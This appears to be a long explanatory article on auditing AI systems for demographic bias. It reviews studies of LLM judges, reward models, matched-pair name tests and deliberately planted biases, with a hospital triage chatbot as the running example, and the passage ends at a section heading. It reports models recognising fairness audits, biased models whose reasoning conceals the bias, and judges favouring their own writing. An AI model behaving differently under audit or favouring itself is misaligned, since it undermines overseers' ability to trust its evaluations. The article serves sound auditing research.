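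LLM judges don't reproduce the judgments of any particular employer's recruiters, and they can favor different groups. In a 2004 American field experiment cited by Anzenberg and colleagues, résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical résumés with African American-sounding names. When Castleman and colleagues forced LLM judges to choose between equally qualified candidates, the judges tended to pick White men least often, although GPT-5's choices were nearly even. The researchers suspect that developers overcorrected for earlier bias. Roy and colleagues compared Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames and found no significant overall difference. Individual scores could still differ sharply. For example, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same résumé 55 under one name and 78 under another.

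Eightfold's results seem to contradict this, since its LLM judges passed some racial groups much less often than others. But the applications came from real people whose experience differed, and Eightfold had removed their names, so the gap could reflect differences in qualifications, bias in how the judges read the rest of the résumé, or both. Castleman and colleagues held qualifications constant, so their study is better evidence about bias, while Eightfold's is closer to the outcomes an employer would see.

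The health service could test whether a scorer would be fairer than its own recruiters by giving both the same matched pairs, such as one written answer under two names. For accents, it could have an actor record the same answer in two accents. If the recruiters mark one version down, their ratings need correcting before anyone trains a scorer on them. If only the scorer does, the recruiters are fairer, at least to that group.

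## Can a scorer detect bias in another system?

Suppose the health service sends its triage chatbot the same message twice, once from a patient called Mary and once from a patient called John. The replies will probably differ, because chatbots vary their wording even when the message stays the same. Someone has to decide which differences matter and check whether they depend on the name. This takes a lot of reading when there are thousands of pairs, so auditors have begun to use scorers.

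### OpenAI's study of names

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested six of OpenAI's own models for bias. They took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies as if each user had a name typical of a particular gender or race. GPT-4o, as the judge, then compared the replies two groups received to the same message.

At first, the researchers told the judge which group had received which reply, and it labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the groups, it often gave the swapped version the same label, although the same difference can't be a stereotype in both directions.

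Hiding the groups reduced the problem. The team now gave the judge two unlabeled replies and had it choose one of three statements: giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Chance alone can still produce a pair that looks like a stereotype. If a user asks for "ECE" projects, for example, the chatbot might suggest ideas for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. If it picks at random, a quarter of the pairs will match education with the woman and engineering with the man, and another quarter will do the opposite. Eloundou and colleagues therefore calculated a net rate:

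$$\text{net rate} = \text{share of pairs that fit the stereotype} - \text{share that reverse it}.$$

When the groups are hidden from the judge, many of its mistakes also cancel out. If it wrongly flags a tenth of the pairs for reasons unrelated to the names, about half of those errors will go in each direction. But a judge that overlooks real stereotypes will still make the net rate too low. And if a chatbot recommends more Asian restaurants to users with Asian-sounding names, a judge that considers this harmful will raise the rate, whether or not people would agree.

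In a random sample of conversations, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for requests to write a story, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task.

### Does the judge agree with people?

Eloundou and colleagues checked the judge by having crowd workers answer much the same question about pairs of replies to publicly available prompts. The table compares the workers' average ratings with those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, one of six other judges they tried.

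| Comparison | Correlation, GPT-4o | Same direction as people, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% | 0.82 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% | 0.69 |

The gender test used only 50 pairs, and the racial tests followed a similar design. With 50 pairs, a correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.56. Llama's 0.69 was the best of seven results for that comparison, so it may be partly due to chance. Still, Llama did about as well as GPT-4o on the other three comparisons. An auditor concerned about bias against Hispanic patients has good reason to test several judges against human raters before choosing one.

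Even the 0.86 correlation for gender is little evidence that a net rate of one in a thousand is accurate. The team chose pairs from across the full range of the judge's ratings, because a random sample would have contained hardly any stereotypes. That makes a high correlation easier to get than in ordinary conversations, where nearly every pair is close to zero. The result supports using GPT-4o to compare tasks or models on gender stereotypes. GPT-4o's ratings also matched the average ratings of male and female workers about equally well, although other groups of raters can see bias very differently.

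The judge was less reliable on subtler differences. When it picked the reply with simpler language, its correlation with people was only 0.48. In one case, it rated one of two corrections of a user's grammar as certainly simpler, while people slightly preferred the other. By its ratings, women received the simpler reply in 52.1% of pairs, but people might not notice a difference that small, or might disagree about which replies were simpler.

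### When replies should differ

Some differences between groups are appropriate, such as a chatbot asking women with abdominal pain, but not men, whether they could be pregnant. A judge can also confuse a reply that discusses a stereotype with one that relies on it.

Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, designed an LLM judge to separate these cases. GPT-5 mini read three replies for each group and gave marks from 1 to 5 for the strength of the bias (B), how relevant the group was to the question (R) and how openly the replies acknowledged the bias (A). It also recorded whether the difference came from refusing to answer one group (F, from 0 to 1). The researchers combined the marks into one score:

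$$\text{score} = B \times \frac{6-R}{5} \times \frac{6-A}{5} \times (1 - 0.5F).$$

A strong, unacknowledged bias (B = 5) scores 5 if the patient's group is irrelevant to the question, but only 1 if the group is highly relevant (R = 5).

The team used this judge to develop 407 questions about sex, race and religion, then put them to nine models. When a start-up founder asked for help proposing a fair split of the shares, Grok 4 suggested 40% for a man and an equal 33% for a woman. Over 65% of the questions about sex drew a biased answer from at least one model. These figures don't measure how often ordinary users encounter bias, because the researchers selected questions likely to provoke it.

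Staab and colleagues report that the judge's scores correlated well with the judgments of 47 people. They also had a second judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, re-score the answers about sex, and the differences were small. The human comparison is the more important evidence, because two judges can agree with each other and still disagree with people.

### A reward model for fairness

A reward model can check a system's written reasoning for bias. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) trained one on 255,000 reasoning steps that Llama models wrote in response to questions that invite stereotyping. GPT-4o mini labeled each step biased or unbiased, and the reward model learned to predict those labels.

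Three of the researchers labeled 100 of the steps themselves. GPT-4o mini matched them 75% of the time, while the researchers matched each other 88% of the time. The gap is much larger after correcting for chance agreement, with an average kappa of 0.23 for GPT-4o mini and 0.61 for the researchers. These figures imply that the researchers labeled roughly 80% of the steps unbiased. A program that labeled every step unbiased would therefore have matched them about 80% of the time, more often than GPT-4o mini did.

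The reward model nevertheless made decisions fairer. Hall and colleagues had a language model reason through each case 32 times, then took a vote that gave more weight to reasoning with higher fairness scores. In predictions of whether American defendants would reoffend, this reduced the gap in false positives between Black and white defendants by 25% to 75% without lowering accuracy. In comment moderation, gaps related to religion and sexual orientation shrank by up to 40%, and gender gaps in guessing people's occupations from their biographies shrank by more than 20%. But when a Mistral model did the reasoning about defendants, the gap in true positives was larger than under a simple majority vote.

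These gains are evidence that the reward model learned something useful, because the researchers measured them without using GPT-4o mini's labels. But a weak signal can improve a vote among 32 attempts and still be too unreliable to classify a single attempt. If the health service used this reward model to report what share of its chatbot's replies were biased, labeling errors could badly distort the figure.

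Hall and colleagues expect the reward model to be best at detecting overt bias, such as reasoning that explicitly cites race. But it can miss whether a stereotype affected the decision. In one example, the reasoning mentioned the stereotype that African American defendants reoffend more often but reached its conclusion mostly on other grounds. In another, the defendant's race contributed to the conclusion. The reward model gave the two examples almost identical scores, 0.744 and 0.745.

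### Planting a known bias

An auditor can measure what a method misses only when the true bias is known. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) created such cases by training copies of a small Llama model to give biased answers to medical questions. Some copies favored rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, some aggressive treatment for young patients, and others low doses for Asian patients.

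A second language model acted as the auditor. It received ten answers that displayed the bias, could question the biased model for up to 15 turns, and then had to describe what was wrong. An LLM judge scored the description against the true bias. Across 163 biased models, the auditor did best on race, followed by gender and then age.

The auditor's success depended heavily on how often the biased model's written reasoning revealed the bias (the correlation was 0.79). Wang and colleagues had trained the models only to choose the biased answers, so the training did not ensure that the explanations would mention the patient's race, sex or age. A scorer that reads explanations would presumably have the same difficulty with a medical system that treats young patients differently without mentioning their age.

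The researchers themselves confirmed each bias by comparing the models' answers to questions with and without the relevant detail, which is much easier for someone who already knows which detail to change.

### Changing the name and comparing decisions

When the audited system gives a mark or makes a decision, an auditor can compare the results across matched pairs without needing a person or scorer to judge them. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used this method on applications from 801 people for teaching jobs in Texas. They audited LLM judges that read each applicant's résumé and interview transcript and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

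The researchers first scored real applicants with GPT-3.5 and compared pass rates across groups. With a pass mark of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants, but with a pass mark of 4 the pattern reversed. The researchers couldn't tell from either result whether the model was biased, because the groups might have differed in their qualifications.

They then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, by changing the name, pronouns and similar details. Across eight models, the versions with women's names generally received moderately higher marks than those with men's names. Most models also gave moderately higher marks to versions with Asian, Black and Hispanic names than to those with White names. Each person's qualifications were the same in all eight versions, so the changed details must have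 caused the differences.

A system can pass this name-swapping test and still discriminate. If it deleted every name before marking the applications, changing the names would make no difference. But when Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues, language models could accurately infer applicants' race and gender from what was left. A system could penalize people based on those inferences, and swapping names would not reveal it.

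### How the form of the audit affects the result

Audits of the same models have reached opposite conclusions about which groups the models favor. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) suggests that the form of the question may be responsible. Lukk gave 14 models requests for financial help, such as an appeal for rent money, under names associated with different groups. The models favored ethnic minorities when they rated one request at a time, but penalized some minority groups when they ranked several together. When they divided $10,000 among the applicants, the racial gap was $36 if the requests were identical except for the names, and $121 if the requests also described different situations.

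Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. In September 2026 they reported on 40,726 requests to five current models. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications with ties allowed. Three settings, three formats and four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian names each with White names, and women's names with men's) gave 36 planned tests. One or two would probably look significant by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and none remained significant.

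The result does not mean that the models treated everyone identically. In the hiring ratings, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names, about half the advantage Lukk found, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 0.092. In the triage ratings, the difference was only 0.003 points. The triage rankings are much less reassuring, because the study could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.23 places, more than three times the largest racial gap in Lukk's rankings.

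Gaebler and colleagues' larger effects do not necessarily conflict with this. They tested older models on real applications, while Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 invented profiles in each setting. Allowing ties may also matter, since Castleman and colleagues found bias against White men when judges could not call a tie.

An application's position in the list affected its rank about as much as the applicant's race or gender did. Being listed first moved an application up by 0.11 places on average. In standardized units, that effect was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but the estimates were too uncertain to show which was larger. An auditor who always listed the White applicant first could easily mistake a preference for the first position for racial bias.

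Vohra and Ravikiran made a similar mistake while testing different wordings. With one version of the instructions, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names 3.43. But the sampling schedule had attached Black names to weaker applications, which already scored 0.43 points lower under the original wording. When the researchers compared the same applications, the apparent bias disappeared.

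### When the model recognizes the audit

Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for the applicants' names. When asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave all four applicants the same rank every time. They may simply have recognized that the applications were equally good, since they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. Even if they were hiding a preference, a list like this can't show whom a model would favor among applicants who differ.

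The researchers therefore also used lists of stronger and weaker applications, rotating the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. Models described only 2% of these lists as bias tests. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was an option in a multiple-choice question, the figure rose to 70%. But the models also chose that option for 74% of similar lists with no demographic contrast, so most of the apparent recognition seems to have come from the leading question.

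An auditor could test the triage chatbot the same way, by mixing patients with different symptoms and rotating the names among them. Sending one patient's message under four names in quick succession would be a poor imitation of normal use.

### Which biases each method can find

Imagine that the health service's chatbot has three faults. The table shows which methods could find them.

| Fault | Comparing urgency levels across matched pairs | LLM judge comparing matched replies | Scorer reading one reply at a time |
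|---|---|---|---|
| Tells patients with Black-sounding names to wait more often | Yes, with enough pairs | Yes, if it notices the change in urgency | Only if the reply reveals the bias |
| Gives women less explanation but the same urgency level | No | Yes, if it notices the missing detail | No |
| Describes rashes only as they look on pale skin, whatever the patient's name | No | No | Yes, if it has the medical knowledge |

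Matched pairs don't reveal the fault in the last row because every patient gets the same inadequate description, even though it does more harm to patients with dark skin. A scorer with the right rubric might detect the fault, but the health service would need to check that with clinicians, especially as most of the physicians in Pfohl and colleagues' study overlooked a racial myth about skin.

Changing names also can't show how the chatbot responds to the way patients write. Lukk cites research by Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that language models produced positive statements about African Americans when asked openly but highly negative associations when dialect was the only clue to race. To test for this, the health service would need matched messages in different dialects, written by people who speak them, and clinicians to confirm that the matched versions describe the same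 symptoms.

Before relying on a result of "no bias found", the health service should test its scorer on bias it has planted deliberately. Vohra and Ravikiran planted bias in their triage rankings. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but their estimate for a gap of 0.10 was 0.08, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The service could take replies that tell patients to be seen today, change "today" to "this week" in 5% of those sent to one group, and check whether its scorer detects the difference.

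## What does the scorer itself favour or miss?

The health service's chatbot could treat every patient equally and still fail a bias audit, because the scorer might score some patients' conversations lower than others. An auditor can look for such preferences by testing the scorer itself with matched pairs.

### Stereotypes that cancel out

Ghazaryan and Dönmez ran several tests of this kind on 27 models, some of them dedicated reward models and others chatbots whose training allows them to score text in a similar way. In a test called StereoSet, the model reads a short context and scores two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. Both make sense, so a model with no leaning would score the stereotyped one higher about half the time.

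The study reports the results as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the anti-stereotypical continuation's wins divided by its losses. Zero means no leaning, and a negative number means that the model favours the stereotype. The results for Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, show why the overall figure can mislead:

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log-odds | Anti-stereotypical continuation wins |
|---|---|---|---|
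| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

The model looks neutral overall only because its leanings on gender and profession offset its leanings on race and religion.

Among the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, higher-ranked ones were better at avoiding racial stereotypes (a rank correlation of 0.56) and religious ones (0.52). The correlation for gender was negative (−0.37), but this could be due to chance and partly reflects the mix of models, since the chatbots clustered near zero. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlation was 0.18, which is also compatible with no relationship. There is firmer evidence that gender stereotypes persist at every rank. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the full set, 12 significantly favoured them and none significantly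 favoured the reverse.

The correlations for race and religion disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only with others from the same base-model family. So an auditor who switches to a higher-ranked model in the same family has little reason to expect fewer stereotypes.

Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. The reward model ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between sentences that differed only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she". On StereoSet, it scored the stereotypical continuation higher in about two-thirds of the gender pairs.

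Some apparent failures came from how the tests were set up. Five reward models were 42% to 56% accurate at choosing the more pleasant of two situations, where chance is 50%. The prompt had not asked for a pleasant situation, and when it did, accuracy on the standard version of the test rose to 69–79%. In a test of everyday moral judgment, about half the pairs combined unrelated texts. With correctly matched pairs and a clear instruction, all five models scored above 95%.

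The format also affected the stereotype results. InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, which looked like a stronger penalty for stereotypes than for irrelevance. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, it scored the relevant sentence higher about 87% of the time. Reward models learn to score replies to requests, so the health service should test its own model on patients' messages and chatbot replies before drawing conclusions from sentence-pair tests.

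### Dialect

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. They used software to translate the prompt, better reply and worse reply of 1,843 RewardBench items into the dialect. Every model then picked the better reply less often, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

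In one item, the request "Can you help me interpret my blood test results?" stayed the same after translation into dialect. When the replies were in standard English, one model preferred the one that recommended seeing a health professional, but when they were in dialect, it preferred the one that eagerly offered to review the results.

The software applies fixed rules and can produce text that nobody would write. Speakers of the dialect had accepted the output of each grammar rule at least 91% of the time. When other speakers rated texts with altered spellings, however, they gave them 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The reward models may therefore have been reacting to odd text in general rather than to the dialect. An auditor could check by making equally odd changes to standard English and seeing whether accuracy falls as much.

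Results on human-written text give the objection some support. All 17 models scored standard English higher when the software had produced the dialect versions. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs in which people had rewritten real dialect texts, mostly tweets, in standard English. Six models scored standard English higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no significant difference.

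The human-written pairs are also inconclusive. Tweets with no prompt are unusual inputs for a reward model, and the pairs can't show whether accuracy falls because neither text was the better reply. So there is little evidence that reward models generally give the dialect lower scores when people write it naturally. They may still be less accurate on it, but nobody has confirmed this on natural text.

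An employer should worry most about a direct preference, because the scorer marks the applicant's own words. In the hospital audit, the patient's message would usually be in the dialect and the chatbot's reply in standard English. Mire and colleagues translated both the messages and the replies when they measured accuracy, so the health service would have to test the mixed combination itself.

### Identity statements

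In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to choose between two answers. They then gave the models two copies of the same answer, one beginning "I am a woman." and the other "I am a man." An unbiased model would choose each copy about half the time. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on votes from Reddit's legal-advice forum chose the woman's copy 90% of the time.

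Statements about identity could also outweigh the quality of the answer. The reward model normally picked the better of two answers 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse answer lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding "I am black." lowered it by 15.

The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on Reddit votes gave higher scores to answers that identified the writer as a woman than as a man, and their scores tended to be highest for Black writers, then Hispanic, then white. Answers with no identity statement scored lowest, so part of the effect may be that these models reward personal disclosure. Models trained on comparisons of chatbot replies usually scored answers higher without an identity statement, and they tended to score "I am white." above "I am black."

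Base models that started with different leanings had similar ones after training on the Reddit data, which suggests that the preference data caused most of this bias. The base-model differences that Christian and colleagues measured were much harder to remove through training, so an auditor should ask about both the base model and the data.

The 90% figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a real audit, because chatbots don't begin their replies with "I am a woman" and these reward models read both answers together, whereas most score one at a time. Still, a patient's message can easily reveal the same information, and the experiment shows that a few irrelevant words can strongly affect a score.

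Kumar and colleagues also tested a remedy, adding copies of the training examples with randomly chosen identity statements so that the reward model could learn to ignore such statements. The statements then had much less effect on accuracy, with little loss in overall performance. Training with racial statements also somewhat reduced the effect of gender statements, and vice versa. A health service that trains its own reward model could do the same fairly cheaply.

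### Do image scorers prefer some faces?

Reward models for images predict how much people will like a generated picture. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the scores these models gave to pictures of people that differed mainly in race or gender. Two of the models, HPS and ImageReward, ranked pictures of white people highest on average, even when the caption was a negative word such as "dishonest".

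The researchers also adjusted the random starting point of image generators to raise a reward model's score. They began with pictures of people from several racial groups and used prompts that didn't mention race. Of the pictures that initially showed non-white people, a classifier labelled 89% as white after optimisation with HPS and 76% after optimisation with ImageReward.

Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their matched pictures sometimes differed in earrings, facial hair or background. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, argues that tests on synthetic images can be badly misleading. Xu lightened or darkened the skin in each picture and changed nothing else. The LAION-Aesthetics scorer seemed to favour darker skin on AI-generated faces, but on photographs of 210 real faces the preference reversed and was less than a sixth as large.

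With the real photographs, LAION-Aesthetics scored the unaltered picture highest, and changes in either direction lowered the score. Lightening or darkening everything except the skin had a similar effect. Xu concludes that the scorer was mostly rewarding fidelity to the original picture. A second scorer, PickScore, behaved similarly.

Xu says these results neither confirm nor refute the earlier study, because skin lightness is only one of the features people associate with race. The fidelity explanation is also weakest for HPS and ImageReward, the scorers with the strongest earlier evidence, because Xu found no clear fidelity preference in either. However, the classifier that labelled people's race relied on CLIP, the image model from which HPS was built. Raising the HPS score could have pushed pictures towards whatever CLIP associates with white faces, so the measured change might be larger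 than the change a person would see.

The dispute matters for any audit that relies on generated pictures. If the health service tested a scorer with AI-generated photographs of the same rash on different skin tones, it should repeat the test with real photographs before attributing a gap in scores to the scorer.

### Position, length and a judge's own writing

LLM judges also respond to features unrelated to who is writing. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons between answers. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of the verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 judge and 12% to 15% of those from four MiniMax judges. Their measure of bias towards padded answers was 55% for the small Qwen3 judge and about 13% for the MiniMax judges. Stronger judges were less biased, but an auditor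 would still need to show the judge every pair in both orders.

A preference for length is harder to interpret, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine LLM judges with trained human raters on 5,364 answers. The judges gave longer answers higher marks, but the association practically disappeared after controlling for the human ratings, apparently because the raters also favoured longer answers. A judge could pass this test and still reward empty padding, because padding may be too rare in ordinary answers to reveal the problem.

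The same study measured whether judges favour their own writing. A judge that gives its own answers the highest marks may simply write the best answers, so the researchers fitted a model that, in simplified form, is

$$\text{judge's mark} = a + b \times \text{human rating} + \gamma \times \text{own answer},$$

where "own answer" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. The number γ is the bonus that a judge gives itself over another model's answer with the same human rating.

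GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The self-preference was small, but so were the gaps between the systems. A difference of about 0.02, about the size of the self-preference, could decide whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher.

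The human raters agreed only weakly after correction for chance (average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28). If their ratings missed some real differences in quality, those differences could appear as favouritism in the model's results. But the main results still held when the researchers replaced the human ratings with scores from LLM judges of other model families.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that LLM judges from all four families it tested favoured text from their own family. Much of this preference was related to the probability the judge's underlying model assigned to the text. Models with similar training tend to assign high probability to similar wording, which may explain the preference. A health service choosing between two vendors' chatbots shouldn't use either vendor's model as its only judge.

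### AI-written résumés

Self-preference could matter even more in hiring, where applicants use language models to write résumés and employers use them to screen. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They had language models write a new summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents. Each model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's.

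After the researchers controlled for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the major models' bias towards their own summaries ranged from 67% to 82%. These figures are differences between two probabilities, so a bias of 82% means that the model chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

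The simulated advantage may be larger than it would be in real hiring, because the judges compared only the applicants' summaries. They didn't see experience or qualifications, which were identical within each pair, and the comparisons weren't for a particular job.

It's also unclear how much of the bias was a preference for the judge's own writing rather than for machine-written prose in general. When the alternative came from another language model, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B showed no consistent preference for their own summaries. DeepSeek-V3 did, with a bias of 69% when its summaries were compared with Llama's and 28% when compared with GPT-4o's. Either kind of preference could disadvantage an applicant who writes without AI help.

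Xu and colleagues reduced the bias against human writing by 17% to 63%, either by telling the judge to ignore where the text came from or by adding the votes of smaller models that favour their own writing less. An employer could try both, then use matched summaries to check how much bias remains.

### Why more judges may not help

Using several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each pass 20% of the chatbot's bad replies. If their errors are independent, a majority vote passes only 10.4% of the bad replies (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If all three pass the same bad replies, the majority vote still passes 20%.

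Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to measure how much a panel is really worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}.$$

The correlation is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases.

Asking the same judge several times adds very little information. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the same Qwen3 judge on LLMBar. With a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.95), or about 1.04 independent votes. Repeated votes from a MiniMax judge had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, so five of them would be worth about 1.3 to 1.4 independent votes.

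Using judges from different companies reduces their shared errors only slightly. Kohli had nine LLM judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. Errors were almost as strongly correlated between families (0.39) as within them (0.44), and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

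Unanimity was also weak evidence of a correct answer. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only about 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the main dataset were worth nearly six such votes.

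The best single judge did about as well as the panel on that dataset and better on two others, by 84% to 78% in one case. But an auditor needs human labels to find out which judge is best. Without those labels, a panel at least protects against picking the worst one.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found much the same when judges rated texts on a scale. The median of several judges' ratings didn't clearly beat the most accurate single judge on any of seven sets of ratings. The study also examined 83 cases in which Jev, a cheaper and faster kind of scorer, was confidently wrong. The median of three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them, even though these judges were stronger models than those in the main experiment.

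Judges could instead review each other's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a second model read Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning on multiple-choice questions and then give the final answer. The questions contained misleading cues, such as a user's opinion or a claim that experts favoured one option.

| Reviewer | Accuracy with false expert opinion | Accuracy with a user's opinion |
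|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 64% |
| GLM-5 | not compared here | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 50% | not compared here |

GPT-4o was a good reviewer for one kind of cue and slightly harmful for the other. Kimi-K2.5 was the worst reviewer of the expert-opinion questions, although it had scored 82% when it answered them alone. A health service would therefore have to test the two models together on the kind of error it wanted to catch, rather than choose the reviewer with the best record as a judge.

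Yang and colleagues got larger gains by having two judges debate. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points when a weak judge debated a strong one. But their software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't save the original responses, so some of the apparent benefit could have come from fixing unreadable verdicts rather than from the debate.

### Changing the judge

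Replacing a judge with a newer or larger one does not reliably improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the next size raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62% and also helped on a set of ordinary chatbot comparisons. After correction for the number of tests, no other step between neighbouring versions made a significant difference. On a third dataset, the largest Qwen3 judge was 77% accurate and the smallest 78%.

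No judge was best on every dataset. GLM-5.1, included for comparison, led on LLMBar, while MiniMax-M2.7 and another comparison model, mimo-v2-pro, each led on a different dataset.

Changing the judge also makes results from different years hard to compare. Suppose the old judge passed 88% of the chatbot's replies last year and a new judge passes 92% this year. The health service should have the new judge mark last year's replies too. If it passes 92% of those as well, changing the judge accounts for the whole increase.

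## What happens when the cases change or the audited system is trained to please the scorer?

A scorer can also become less trustworthy even if nobody replaces it. Suppose the health service validates its scorer in spring. By autumn, the chatbot also serves a district where many patients write in Polish, a new phone app has caused many typing errors in messages, and the vendor has released a new version of the chatbot. The Polish messages are a new kind of case, the typing errors change only the wording, and the new version changes the replies that the scorer marks. These are all examples of distribution shift, a difference between the cases people used to check a scorer and the cases it now scores.

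A change in the cases can make the scorer less accurate. It can also make the scorer's confidence misleading, so the health service no longer knows which marks a clinician should check.

### New kinds of case

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured both effects on an early reward model that chose the better of two summaries, in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They calculated the model's confidence in a choice by converting the gap between the two scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. They machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

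| Translated text | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Source texts | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| Summaries | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translating the summaries hurt the model's performance much more than translating the source texts. Inserting, deleting or replacing a few random words in the summaries lowered the model's accuracy faster than its confidence, while changing many words lowered both. The model was therefore most overconfident about text that was only slightly unfamiliar.

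If a health service sends low-confidence cases to clinicians, the scorer would flag too few of the new ones. LeVine and colleagues also tried to recognise unfamiliar text from the scores, but the AUROC was only 0.73 for translated summaries and 0.63 for translated source texts. A program that identifies languages would detect translations far better, but changes that nobody thought to look for are harder to catch.

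Scorers differ a lot in how well they work in languages other than English. For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages. On average, LLM judges scored 3% lower in these languages than in English, and reward models scored more than 8% lower, with a worst case of over 13%. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, scored between 82% and 85% in every language. URM, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 80% in Spanish but 64% in Hebrew. Better translations raised the scores, so translation errors probably account for some of the drop.

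With a new hospital or occupation, patients may have different problems, or a good answer may have to meet different standards. Translation tests change only the language, so they can't show how much these differences matter. Hickman and colleagues' interview engines lost little accuracy on new questions, but new questions are a smaller change than a new occupation.

New test questions can reveal whether a scorer has become too closely fitted to a familiar benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* mostly from unreleased questions that real users had asked chatbots, and leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original. But the new test is also harder because models choose from four answers instead of two. A model that picks the better of two answers 90% of the time would pick the best of four only 73% of the time (0.9³), if its three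 comparisons were independent. The format alone could account for 17 points of the drop.

### The same content in different words

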